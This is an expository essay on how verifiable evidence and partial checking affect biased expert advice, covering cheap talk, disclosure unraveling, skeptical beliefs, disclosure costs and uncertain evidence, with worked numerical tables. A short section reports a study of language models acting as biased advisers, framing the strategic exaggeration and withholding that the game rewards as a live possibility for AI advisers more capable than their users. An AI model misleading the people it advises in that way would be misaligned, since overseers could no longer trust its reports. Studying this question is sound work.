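# Verifiable evidence and partial checking as remedies for biased expert advice

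## Why does biased expert advice lose information, and what counts as evidence?

In economics, strategic communication is the study of what an informed party tells a less informed one when the two want different decisions. The informed party is the expert (the "sender" in most papers), and the party who hears the report and decides is the overseer (the "receiver"). The expert might be an engineer reporting to a ministry or a division manager asking headquarters for money. The subject took its present form in the early 1980s, when Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when nobody can check what the expert says. At about the same time, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied experts who can prove what they say and found that far more can get through.

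### An adviser and a foundation

Suppose a foundation must decide how large a grant to give a project. Its adviser has studied the project and knows its quality, a number t between 0 and 1. The foundation knows only that every value of t is equally likely. As a share of the largest possible grant, the best grant for the foundation is t, but the adviser wants t + b. Here b is the bias, the gap between the decision the expert wants and the one that is best for the overseer given the facts. Both sides know b. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual grant and the one it wants, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

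According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the expert and the decision-maker both want a higher decision when the facts call for one, and they differ only over the level. Any communication that remains between them depends on this partial agreement.

The expert's type is everything it privately knows, which for now is just t. Types pool when they send the same message, so the overseer cannot tell them apart. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, with beliefs consistent with them, such that neither party gains by changing its strategy alone. The overseer's loss is its mean squared error about t. A foundation that hears nothing gives 0.5 to every project and has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of that loss, about 0.29, is its typical error.

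### What talk achieves on its own

Cheap talk is a statement that is free to make and that nobody can check. If the foundation believes the number it hears, an adviser who sees quality t reports t + b and gets exactly the grant it wants. If the foundation learns to subtract b from every report, the adviser adds 2b instead. No equilibrium has a separate message for every quality, however small the bias.

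Vaguer messages do better. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the expert in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only the interval that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem itself is correct.)

An example with b = 0.05 shows why vagueness helps. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high". If the labels split the range at 0.5, the foundation gives 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". An adviser with a project of quality 0.48 wants 0.53, which is nearer to 0.75, so it says "high" and the foundation can no longer trust the labels. If the split is at 0.4 instead, the grants become 0.2 and 0.7. An adviser at exactly 0.4 wants 0.45, which is halfway between them, so everyone below the split prefers to say "low" and everyone above it prefers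 "high". Advisers would still like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" instead of "low" raises the grant by half the budget, which is too much for an adviser with a project below 0.4. In general, the split is at 1/2 − 2b.

The same balancing works for more than two categories. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the algebra. At each boundary the expert must be indifferent between the decisions on either side, and this forces each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths must add up to 1, so the lowest interval has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1) when there are N of them. That length has to be positive, which gives the limit on how finely the expert can speak:

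2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Inside an interval of length ℓ the overseer's mean squared error is ℓ²/12. Weighting each interval by its length gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from having N equal categories. The second is the additional loss because the categories are unequal, with fine distinctions among poor projects and coarse ones among good projects.

For b = 0.05, at most three categories are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1 and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the foundation gives 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, depending on the category. The loss is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.016. The results for other biases follow.

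| Bias b | Most categories | Boundaries | Loss | Share of the original loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

At b = 1/4, the split between "low" and "high" reaches zero and communication stops. Even an adviser with a worthless project now wants a grant of 0.25, and is equally happy with no grant or the 0.5 that an uninformed foundation gives. Every adviser with a better project strictly prefers the 0.5. No adviser gains by admitting to low quality, so the foundation hears the same thing from everyone.

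These figures are for cheap talk at its best. Another equilibrium, called babbling, exists at every bias. In it, the overseer ignores the expert and the expert says nothing useful. Jain and Roy assume that the parties reach the finest equilibrium available because both prefer it. The expert prefers it because its loss, averaged over all the facts it might face, equals the overseer's loss plus b² (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course). The overseer expects exaggeration and corrects for it on average, so the expert gains nothing from its bias and still suffers from the vagueness. With b = 0.05, the adviser's average loss is about 0.018. If it could make the foundation believe the exact truth, that loss would fall to 0.0025. Both parties would therefore gain from a way to make the expert's statements credible.

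More elaborate forms of conversation recover some information, though not much. The cutoff at 1/4 applies to a single message that arrives intact. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) study conversations with several rounds, where a lottery that neither side controls decides whether the talk continues. In the class of conversations they analyze, some information gets through at biases up to 1/√8, about 0.354. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) add random errors to messages. Because the overseer knows that a "low" report may be an error, it responds with a somewhat higher decision, which makes an expert with bad news more willing to report it. This noise makes some communication possible at biases between 1/4 and 1/2. It can also help at lower biases, but in their worked case of b = 0.1 the loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Chen and colleagues note that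 when b is 1/2 or more, even a neutral mediator who filters the messages cannot do better than silence.

### When the expert always wants a yes

So far, the adviser's preferred decision has changed with the facts, but many advisers want the same decision whatever the facts are. Suppose the decision is whether to fund the project, and the adviser wants a yes regardless of its quality.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2026) explains why talk then conveys nothing. If one message brought a higher chance of funding than another, every adviser would send it, including those with the worst projects. All the messages advisers send must therefore lead to the same chance of funding, so the foundation decides as it would without an adviser. Suppose a project is worth funding only if its quality exceeds 0.6. The average quality is 0.5, so the foundation rejects every project, including the four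 in ten that are worth funding. If the bar were 0.4, it would fund every project, and four in ten grants would be mistakes.

In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) list familiar cases: a lawyer who wants a favorable ruling whatever happened, a seller who wants a sale, and an applicant who wants the job. They conclude that in such settings information cannot be credibly conveyed without evidence. This is right for a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy the only product on offer, but it is a little too strong as a general rule, because a third option can make cheap talk credible. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale but does not care which good the buyer takes, so it can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from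 1/2 to 2/3.

### Advisers that know more than their users

Economists built these models with human experts in mind, but language models now give advice too. They summarize records the user has not read and recommend purchases, sometimes on behalf of a company that profits from the sale. When a language model is also more capable than its user, the user may lack both the facts behind the advice and the skill to judge it.

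*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the expert in the Crawford and Sobel game. The models saw the fact (t), their bias (b) and the payoff rule, and sent one message. They usually stated the fact plus their bias, rather than a category. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of t + b. On a scale from 0 for an empty message to 1 for full revelation, the messages scored about 0.82 at b = 0.12, where the most informative equilibrium would score 0.18. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

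An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. This seems more encouraging than the theory, but I would be reckless to rely on it.

The researchers could recover the information because they calibrated their reading of the messages against the true facts, which a non-expert overseer does not have. The models are able to play the game, so inability does not explain their candor. When the researchers told them how many categories the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. Their candor is a disposition that training happened to produce, and the game's incentives do not sustain it.

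### What makes evidence hard

Hard evidence is a message that an expert can send only if what it shows is true, whatever the expert's motives. Ben-Porath and colleagues formalize this by listing the messages that each type of expert can send. In cheap talk, anyone can say anything, so the lists are identical. Evidence exists when the lists differ, and a message then proves only that its sender is one of the types whose list includes it. For example, a deed in someone's name proves that the person has owned a house or obtained a forgery. If forgery is easy, the deed is on nearly everyone's list and proves very little.

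Their simplest example has two types, a person who can play the piano and a person who cannot. The pianist can play a classical sonata or bang on the keys at random, while the other person can only bang on the keys. Playing a sonata therefore proves that someone can play, but no performance can prove that someone cannot, because a pianist can also bang on the keys.

The asymmetry also applies to the foundation's adviser. An adviser with an audited trial that met its targets can produce the audit. An adviser who never ran a trial cannot prove that, and so looks the same as one who ran a trial and hid the result. Once the model includes evidence, a project's type must include it too. Two projects of quality 0.7, one with an audit on file and one without, belong to different types even though they deserve the same grant.

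How much an expert can prove also depends on how much it can show at one time. Much of the theory assumes what economists call normality, which means that each type has a single message that proves as much as all of its evidence together. If the overseer accepts complete files, handing one over is such a message. Under normality, an expert who leaves evidence out does so by choice.

A time limit breaks the condition. A second piano example from Ben-Porath and colleagues has four types of people: one who cannot play, one who plays only classical music, one who plays only blues, and one who plays everything. The audition allows only one piece, so the all-round pianist can prove an ability to play classical music or blues but not both, even with no wish to hide anything. Suppose that the four types are equally common, that the specialists play what they know, and that the all-round pianist picks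 between the two styles by tossing a coin. A listener who hears a sonata should then put the chance that the pianist can play everything at only one in three.

For a non-expert overseer, the limit may well be its own attention. If the adviser can deliver three thousand pages but the foundation only has time to understand twenty, then only those twenty count as evidence, and someone has to choose which twenty it reads.

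### Who picks the evidence

One remedy for biased advice lets the expert decide which true documents to show. The other lets the overseer hear claims that may be false and then decide which to check. In the short audition, a pianist who chooses the piece will pick one they play well. If the listener chooses the piece after hearing the pianist's claims, a classical specialist who claimed to play everything risks being asked to play blues.

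Ball and Gao study the version in which the overseer chooses what to check. The overseer is a buyer who can inspect one attribute of a product after hearing the seller's pitch. The paper contrasts this with disclosure games, in which the facts themselves determine which messages the seller can send. But if the seller can predict from the pitch what the buyer will inspect, as when the buyer always checks the attribute the seller points to, the seller is in effect choosing the evidence. A buyer who picks at random among the attributes the seller recommends gets the seller to convey more than the inspection itself verifies.

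It also matters whether the overseer can commit, meaning bind itself in advance to a rule for checking or deciding. Ball and Gao's buyer cannot, and does whatever looks best after the pitch. By contrast, when a foundation publishes its audit rules, its adviser can work out beforehand how the foundation will respond to a given claim.

Most real advice falls somewhere between free invention and perfect proof. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places both on one scale by giving the expert a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might come from random audits with fines, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studies, almost every type of expert overstates, because the overseer discounts claims and an expert who told the truth would look worse than it is. The overseer can still infer the quality of poor projects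 from the inflated claims. Experts with the best projects can't inflate their claims enough to stand out, so they pool at the highest claim available.

Kartik then lets the expert stay vague or silent without penalty. At the cheap-talk end of the scale, a large conflict of interest leads to babbling, as in the bottom row of the table above. At the other end, where the expert can't lie but can still stay silent, the overseer learns everything through a chain of reasoning about silence that economists call unraveling.

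## When does the ability to prove things force an expert to tell everything?

Suppose the foundation's adviser holds a certificate that states the true quality of its project. The adviser can show or withhold the certificate but cannot alter it, and wants the largest possible grant whatever the quality. For now, suppose quality takes only five values, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all equally likely. In every equilibrium, the foundation learns the quality of every project. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this result for sellers and buyers.

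### How silence unravels

If every adviser withheld its certificate, the foundation would give each of them the average, 0.5. The adviser with the 0.9 project would do better to show its certificate and receive 0.9. Once it does, the four silent advisers average 0.4, so the adviser at 0.7 gains by showing its certificate too. The average among the silent advisers drops to 0.3, so the adviser at 0.5 shows its certificate, and then to 0.2, so the adviser at 0.3 does the same. The adviser at 0.1 receives 0.1 whether or not it shows its certificate, because the foundation now takes silence to mean 0.1.

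These rounds show why no other outcome is stable, but they don't have to actually happen. If advisers with different projects all stay silent, the foundation gives each of them the average of what their projects deserve. The adviser with the best project deserves more than that and can prove it, so that adviser has a reason to speak.

Milgrom gives a shorter proof. Every adviser can secure a grant equal to the project's quality by showing the certificate, so in equilibrium no grant is below that quality. The foundation's estimates are right on average, so the grants must average 0.5, as the qualities do. Because no grant is too low and the average is correct, no grant can be too high either.

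The argument also holds when quality can be anything from 0 to 1, and in that case the foundation's loss falls from 0.083 to zero. It doesn't depend on competition or reputation. Grossman studied a single seller who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

### Assuming the worst

The same outcome follows if the foundation assumes the lowest quality consistent with the evidence shown. Economists call this a skeptical belief. Grossman illustrates it with a seller whose boxes hold from 0 to 100 apples. If a box is labeled "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box.

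A seller facing this buyer can gain only by ruling out numbers below the true one. So it proves the highest minimum it truthfully can, and the buyer's assumption turns out to be correct. The skeptical buyer reads the seller's motives accurately, and needs no past dealings with the seller to do so.

The apples also show that exact proof is unnecessary. In an example from Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a person with $20 can prove they have it by laying it on the table, but can never prove that they have no more money hidden elsewhere. If the person wants to look rich, the first proof is enough. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when experts always want to look better, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if and only if every type can prove something that rules out all lower types.

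### What the argument takes for granted

The foundation must know that the adviser has a certificate. Otherwise an adviser with a bad one can stay silent and pass for an adviser who never had any, so the foundation can't infer from silence that the certificate is bad. Milgrom acknowledges that his model is extreme in this respect, because his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

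For the adviser to disclose everything, showing the certificate must be free, because each step of the argument relies on a small gain. When silence is worth 0.2, the adviser at 0.3 gains only 0.1 by speaking up, and a small expense would cancel that gain.

The foundation must also be able to understand the evidence it sees, which is hard for a non-expert. Grossman's example is a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining the contribution to a patient might require four years of medical training, so it doesn't work as evidence for that patient. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that.

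Grossman adds in a footnote that the theorem fits cases where a few specific facts matter and the buyer can ask for them. A house may have so many possible defects that the buyer does not know what to ask. Skepticism is hard to apply then, because an overseer notices silence only on questions it has thought of. The law could require sellers to disclose everything material, but Grossman warns that fear of lawsuits leads them to disclose so much information, much of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal quality.

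To be skeptical, a decision maker must also know which way the expert leans, since assuming "the worst" means assuming whatever is worst for the expert. The foundation needs to know only that the adviser wants more money rather than less, not how strong the bias is.

The foundation also has to draw the right inference from silence. Suppose it treats silence as uninformative and gives 0.5 to every adviser who shows nothing. Every adviser below 0.5 then keeps quiet, and with quality uniform on 0 to 1 the loss is 0.042, half the loss with no information. Experiments can show how far real people make this error.

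Finally, the foundation must give a larger grant whenever its estimate rises. The adviser at 0.9 discloses its evidence because an estimate of 0.9 brings a larger grant than 0.5. If both estimates led to the same grant, the adviser would have no reason to disclose.

### Why a larger bias need not hurt

Crawford and Sobel's adviser wants a grant of t + b for a project of quality t. If the adviser proves the project's quality, the grant is b less than the adviser wants. If the adviser stays silent, a skeptical foundation gives nothing, which is t + b less than the adviser wants. The adviser therefore prefers to prove the quality whether b is 0.05 or 5, and the foundation's loss is zero either way. With talk alone, the loss is 0.016 at b = 0.05 and 0.083 at b = 0.25.

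In cheap talk, the adviser is honest because it fears getting too large a grant, and a large bias removes that fear. When the adviser has hard evidence, it discloses it because it wants to look better, which remains true even if its bias is large.

The ability to prove things forces an adviser to tell everything when the adviser can rule out every worse project. A more general theory of disclosure shows that the size of the bias matters again when the evidence is weaker.

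### When the expert does not simply want more

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended the result to experts whose favored decision changes with the facts, still assuming that every type of expert can prove exactly what it is. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, restates their conditions for every equilibrium to be fully revealing. Both parties must want a higher decision when the facts are higher. The bias must either point the same way throughout or change direction once, with the expert wanting a lower decision than the overseer at the low end and a higher one at the high end.

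Mathis gives a medical example of a bias that changes direction. A doctor diagnoses a patient, who must authorize the surgery. Both want more intrusive surgery the worse the condition is, but a relatively healthy patient wants more surgery than the doctor does, and a very sick patient wants less. If the doctor withholds the diagnosis, the patient should assume a middling condition, the one case where the two agree. That assumption leads to more surgery than the doctor wants for a healthy patient and less for a sick one, so the doctor prefers to show the results in both cases. The skeptical belief is still the one that gives the expert no reason to hide, but here it lies in the middle of the range.

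Seidmann and Winter also found a broader condition that guarantees at least one fully revealing equilibrium. Full revelation can fail when two types of adviser would each rather be mistaken for the other. Suppose an adviser likes to compensate weak projects, and wants a grant of 0.55 for a project of quality 0.4 but only 0.45 for one of quality 0.6. The adviser proves only that the quality is either 0.4 or 0.6. If the foundation responds with a grant of 0.4, the adviser with the better project gets closer to its preferred grant than it would by revealing the truth. If the foundation responds with 0.6, the adviser with the worse project does. Any grant in between is better for both than the truth. Whatever the foundation believes, at least one of them prefers the vague statement, so full revelation fails even though each could prove its exact quality.

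Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, turned this into a general test that also covers partial proof. In their test, an arrow runs from one type to another whenever the first would like the overseer to mistake it for the second. A worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to imitate. Every finite group has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows never form a circle. If there are no circles, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if each type has its own message proving that it belongs to some group in which it is a worst-case type.

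In the foundation example, the test shows how much evidence is enough. An adviser with bias b whose project has quality t wants to pass it off as a better one only if the better project's quality is below t + 2b. Beyond that point, the grant would be further from what the adviser wants than the grant it would get by telling the truth. An adviser who claims a quality of 0.7 therefore needs to rule out only the qualities between 0.7 − 2b and 0.7.

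At b = 0.05, the record only needs to exclude the range from 0.6 to 0.7. An adviser at 0.3 might be able to produce the same record but would not want a grant of 0.7. At b = 0.25, the record must exclude everything from 0.2 to 0.7. The evidence required grows with the bias until b = 0.35, from which point the record must exclude every worse project.

When the arrows do form a circle, extra evidence can even do harm. Hagenbach and colleagues construct a case in which a fully revealing equilibrium disappears after the expert gains one more message, because several types can now hide behind it together. (They restrict attention to equilibria in which the overseer blames each unexpected message on a single type.)

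They also show what happens when the overseer does not know which way the expert leans. In their example, recast here as a purchase, a ministry is choosing between supplier A, supplier B and keeping its present supplier. A consultant has a test report that proves which new supplier is better, but the consultant is loyal to one of them, and the ministry doesn't know which. The four combinations of better supplier and favored supplier are equally likely.

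If the ministry takes silence as evidence for one supplier, A or B, consultants loyal to that supplier hide reports that favor the other. The ministry could threaten to keep its present supplier if the consultant stays silent, but this works only if the ministry likes that option at least as much as a blind choice between A and B, and if the consultant would rather see the rival win than see no change. Otherwise, the ministry will at best see the report when it suits the consultant, which is half the time, even though it knows the report exists and could easily read it.

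### When the overseer can only approve or refuse

The remaining failure occurs even if the adviser can prove every true statement and the foundation knows its motives. Suppose again that the foundation decides only whether to fund a project, and that a project is worth funding if its quality exceeds 0.4. In one equilibrium, every adviser whose project exceeds 0.4 proves that it does, and the foundation refuses the rest. But Ben-Porath and colleagues point out a second equilibrium in which the advisers prove nothing and the foundation funds every project, as it would without an adviser. An adviser whose project has a quality of 0.9 could raise the foundation's opinion of it by proving this, but has no reason to because the project is funded anyway.

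If the bar is 0.6, the average project falls short, so advisers can no longer get funding by staying completely silent. They can still withhold a great deal. Suppose every adviser whose project is at 0.2 or above proves only that it is at least 0.2. The average quality in this group is exactly 0.6, so the foundation is willing to fund these projects. Advisers with projects below 0.2 cannot prove the same, and those with projects above 0.6 have no reason to prove more.

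*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) shows that this is a general problem. It compares disclosure with a benchmark from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which the expert commits in advance to an investigation and must report the full result. In their example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and an equal number of innocent ones, so the judge convicts in 60% of cases.

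Titova proves that an expert who cannot commit in this way can, in some equilibrium, do as well as one who can, if the overseer has two options, the expert always wants the same one chosen, and the possible facts are fine-grained enough. In the expert's worst equilibrium, the overseer acts as if fully informed.

The table applies this to the foundation. The foundation's gain is an average over all projects, where a funded project contributes the amount by which it exceeds the bar (negative if it falls short) and a refused project contributes zero.

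| Bar | Equilibrium | Projects funded | Grants below the bar | Foundation's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Full revelation | 60% | none | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | Best for the adviser | 100% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | Full revelation | 40% | none | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | Best for the adviser | 80% | 50% | 0 |

Without an adviser, the foundation would also gain 0.10 at the lower bar and 0 at the higher one. So the advice adds nothing to the foundation's gain in the adviser's favorite equilibrium, even though the adviser could have proved anything.

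In a later paper of the same title, Titova and Zhang (2025) study overseers with any finite number of options. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) summarizes Titova and Zhang's finding for experts who want the same thing whatever the facts. Such an expert can match the commitment benchmark if and only if some best plan involves no randomization and leaves no type wishing to reveal itself. The prosecutor's plan fails this test because it incriminates three in seven innocent defendants at random. A prosecutor who knew the defendant was innocent and could choose what to say would always pick the message that leads to a conviction.

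A third option does not solve the problem. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) describes a buyer who chooses between nothing, a product, and the product with an add-on. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least 0.5, and the add-on too if it is at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the product with the add-on.

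In its best equilibrium, the seller puts products of quality 0.25 to 0.3125 in the same category as those above 0.6875. The category's average quality is 0.75, so the buyer buys any product in it, even though some are not worth buying. The seller makes a sale 75% of the time, although only half of all products are worth buying. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same market also has an equilibrium with full revelation, and others with every level of profit in between.

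Giving the foundation many more options does help. An expert can always prove enough to get the decision its quality deserves, so no expert ends up with less. If grants rise in equal steps, the foundation can underestimate a project only by the distance from the project's quality down to the bottom of its step, which averages half a step. By Milgrom's averaging argument, overestimates must balance underestimates, so the foundation's average error is at most one full step in any equilibrium. With ten grant levels, that limit is 0.1, compared with an average error of 0.25 for a foundation that knows nothing.

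An overseer that can only say yes or no can also protect itself if it can commit to funding a project only when the adviser proves that the project's quality is above the bar. Every adviser with a good project then produces the proof. The overseer has to commit because, when the average project is acceptable, it would rather fund than refuse if it has heard nothing from anyone.

Flexible decisions can also discourage disclosure if the overseer uses the information to leave the expert with nothing. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she does, the monopolist charges that much and she gains nothing. Their result covers settings where the expert never gains from full revelation, every message has a worst-case type and the possible facts are continuous. In these settings, almost any outcome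 that some flow of information could produce, from full revelation to complete silence, is close to an equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. Headquarters can expect the same range of outcomes from its divisions if it cuts each budget to the minimum that the division proves it needs.

### When proof costs something

The simplest reason full disclosure can fail is that disclosing has a cost. Early studies of this include Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Lipman notes that low types won't disclose when there is such a cost.

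Suppose that quality is uniform on 0 to 1, that the adviser wants as much money as possible, and that proving quality costs it c, in the same units as the grant. Advisers below some cutoff stay silent, and the foundation gives them their average, which is half the cutoff. An adviser exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two choices:

cutoff − c = cutoff/2, so cutoff = 2c.

The loss comes only from the silent group and equals (2c)³/12.

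| Cost of proof | Silent below | Grant after silence | Loss | Share of the original loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 88% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.043 | 49% |
| 0.50 or more | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0% |

A moderate cost of proof does the foundation little harm, because only the advisers with the worst projects stay silent, and the foundation can infer from their silence roughly how good those projects are. Even when proof costs a quarter of the largest possible grant, the foundation loses less than it does from cheap talk with a bias of only 0.05.

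The adviser bears most of the burden. Certificates leave the average grant at 0.5, but when proof costs 0.1, four in five advisers pay for it. An adviser who did not yet know its project's quality would therefore prefer that certificates did not exist.

A larger bias makes costly disclosure more likely. Suppose again that the adviser wants a grant of t + b, and that providing proof costs it as much as receiving a grant 0.1 away from the one it wants. When b = 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which advisers with t below about 0.12 stay silent. When b = 0.5, the cutoff falls to about 0.02, because being underestimated hurts an adviser more when it already receives much less than it wants.

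Grossman accepts that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and offers warranties as a substitute. A lawyer would need a lot of time to explain every past case to a client, who might not follow the explanation. The lawyer can much more simply offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. In Grossman's model, sellers of every quality offer a full warranty, and the buyer treats anything less as an attempt to mislead. The buyer never learns the quality and doesn't need to, since the warranty makes a good and a bad product equally safe to buy. This works only if both sides can observe the outcome afterwards and the buyer can't influence it.

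## What if the overseer cannot tell whether evidence was withheld?

The unraveling argument works only if the foundation knows that its adviser has a certificate. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studies the case where the foundation does not know this, and Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) corrects Dye's analysis.

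### Where the unraveling stops

In Dye's model, the adviser holds a certificate with probability q, which is the same for good and bad projects. An adviser with a certificate can show it or stay silent, but one without a certificate can only stay silent, because saying "I have no certificate" proves nothing when anybody could say it.

Write v for the project's quality and v* for the grant that the foundation gives after silence. The adviser wants as much money as possible, so it shows a certificate when v is above v* and hides it when v is below. The foundation knows this, and sets v* equal to the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

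v* = E[v | no evidence, or v at most v*].

Suppose q is 0.5 and quality is uniform on 0 to 1. If the foundation gave 0.5 after silence, every adviser with a certificate below 0.5 would hide it. The silent group would then average 0.417, so advisers with certificates between 0.417 and 0.5 would do better to show them. Once they do, the average falls to 0.414, and the unraveling stops there. Advisers without certificates can't leave the silent group, and their projects average 0.5, which keeps the group's average up.

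Ben-Porath and colleagues note that v* is unique whatever the distribution of quality. This is because raising the cutoff has two effects on what silence means, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out. More advisers hide, which makes silence more suspicious, but the additional ones have better projects than those already hiding. As the cutoff rises, the silent group's average falls while the added projects are worse than it, then rises once they are better. The average is therefore lowest where it equals the cutoff, and the two can be equal only once.

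With uniform quality, the condition becomes

qv*² + 2(1 − q)v* − (1 − q) = 0,

which gives v* = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q). The share of advisers who stay silent turns out to be s, and the foundation's loss is v*²/3. If advisers always showed the certificates they had, the loss would be (1 − q)/12.

| Chance of proof q | Grant after silence v* | Advisers who stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding proof | Loss | Loss if advisers show all proof |
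|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% | 0.019 | 0.0083 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |

As q rises, advisers disclose more, and complete unraveling is the limit. (This pattern is not universal. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) studies agents who pass signals on to successors, and finds that they become more selective when messages get through more reliably.)

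### What a small doubt costs

The share of advisers who stay silent grows with the square root of the share who lack a certificate, so even a small chance that an adviser has no certificate lets many others hide bad news. When one adviser in a hundred lacks a certificate, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten of those are hiding something. To reduce the silent share to one in a hundred, only one adviser in ten thousand could lack a certificate. Advisers hide the worst projects, so if a terrible project does more damage than squared error implies, these losses understate the problem.

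An honest adviser without a certificate is underfunded because other advisers withhold theirs. Its project is worth 0.5 on average, but it receives only 0.24 when the probability q that an adviser has a certificate is 0.9, and 0.09 when q is 0.99. A higher q therefore helps the foundation but hurts honest advisers who have no certificate. As q approaches 1, the foundation's loss approaches four times what it would be if every adviser with a certificate showed it, and nearly all of that loss comes from underfunding advisers who have none.

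These figures assume an adviser who always wants more. Doubt does much less harm when the bias is small. Suppose the adviser wants a grant of v + b and can only show its certificate or stay silent. It hides the certificate only if v*, the grant after silence, is closer to what it wants than v, the grant it would get by showing the certificate. This happens when v lies between v* − 2b and v*. With b = 0.05 and q = 0.9, the foundation gives 0.455 after silence, and advisers hide only certificates between 0.355 and 0.455. An adviser with a very poor project shows its certificate because 0.455 is far more than it wants. The loss is 0.0088, only slightly above the 0.0083 from full candor. Once b reaches about 0.12, advisers hide the worst news too, and the outcome is the same as in Dye's model.

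### Many pieces of evidence

Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) applied the idea to a firm with many projects, each of which succeeds or fails. The manager learns some of the results and can show the market any of them. In a simplified version, the firm has ten projects and its value is the number of successes. Each project succeeds with probability 1/2, and the manager learns each result with probability 0.9.

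Suppose the manager has seen four of ten projects succeed and five fail. If the market assumed that managers report everything they have seen, it would expect 4.5 successes after a full report, but 7 after a report of the four successes alone, because it would give each of the other six projects an even chance of success. Full disclosure therefore cannot be an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Shin studies, managers show every success and no failures.

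The market corrects for the manager's withholding. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) shows that if projects succeed with probability r, an undisclosed one has succeeded with probability (r − qr)/(1 − qr). Here that is 1 in 11, so the market expects 4.55 successes after seeing four, which is almost what it would expect after a full report. Its mean squared error per project is 0.045, compared with 0.025 under full disclosure and 0.25 with no report. The manager hides half of what it knows, but the market still learns most of it, because the manager probably knows any result it doesn't disclose, and that result is therefore probably a failure.

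A poor report also leaves more uncertainty than a good one. If a manager has ten projects, showing eight successes leaves two projects in doubt, while showing only two leaves eight. Under full disclosure, the remaining doubt would depend only on how many results the manager showed. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, a late success raises the market's estimate more than an early one, because the market suspects failure after a long silence. Shin calls the equilibrium in which managers remove all the bad news a caricature, and concedes that more complicated equilibria exist.

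In Shin's model, the market at least knows that there are ten projects. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) drops that assumption. A new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it approaches investors. They don't know when it started, and the manager can cut off the beginning of the trading record. However long a record the manager shows, investors can't rule out that earlier losses are missing.

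In Jiang's equilibrium, some managers disclose early losses that they could have cut by starting the record later, and the investors' estimate is no lower for it. This happens because, if every fund whose record looks bad from every possible starting date showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that a fund with slightly more losing weeks than winning ones would do better to show them.

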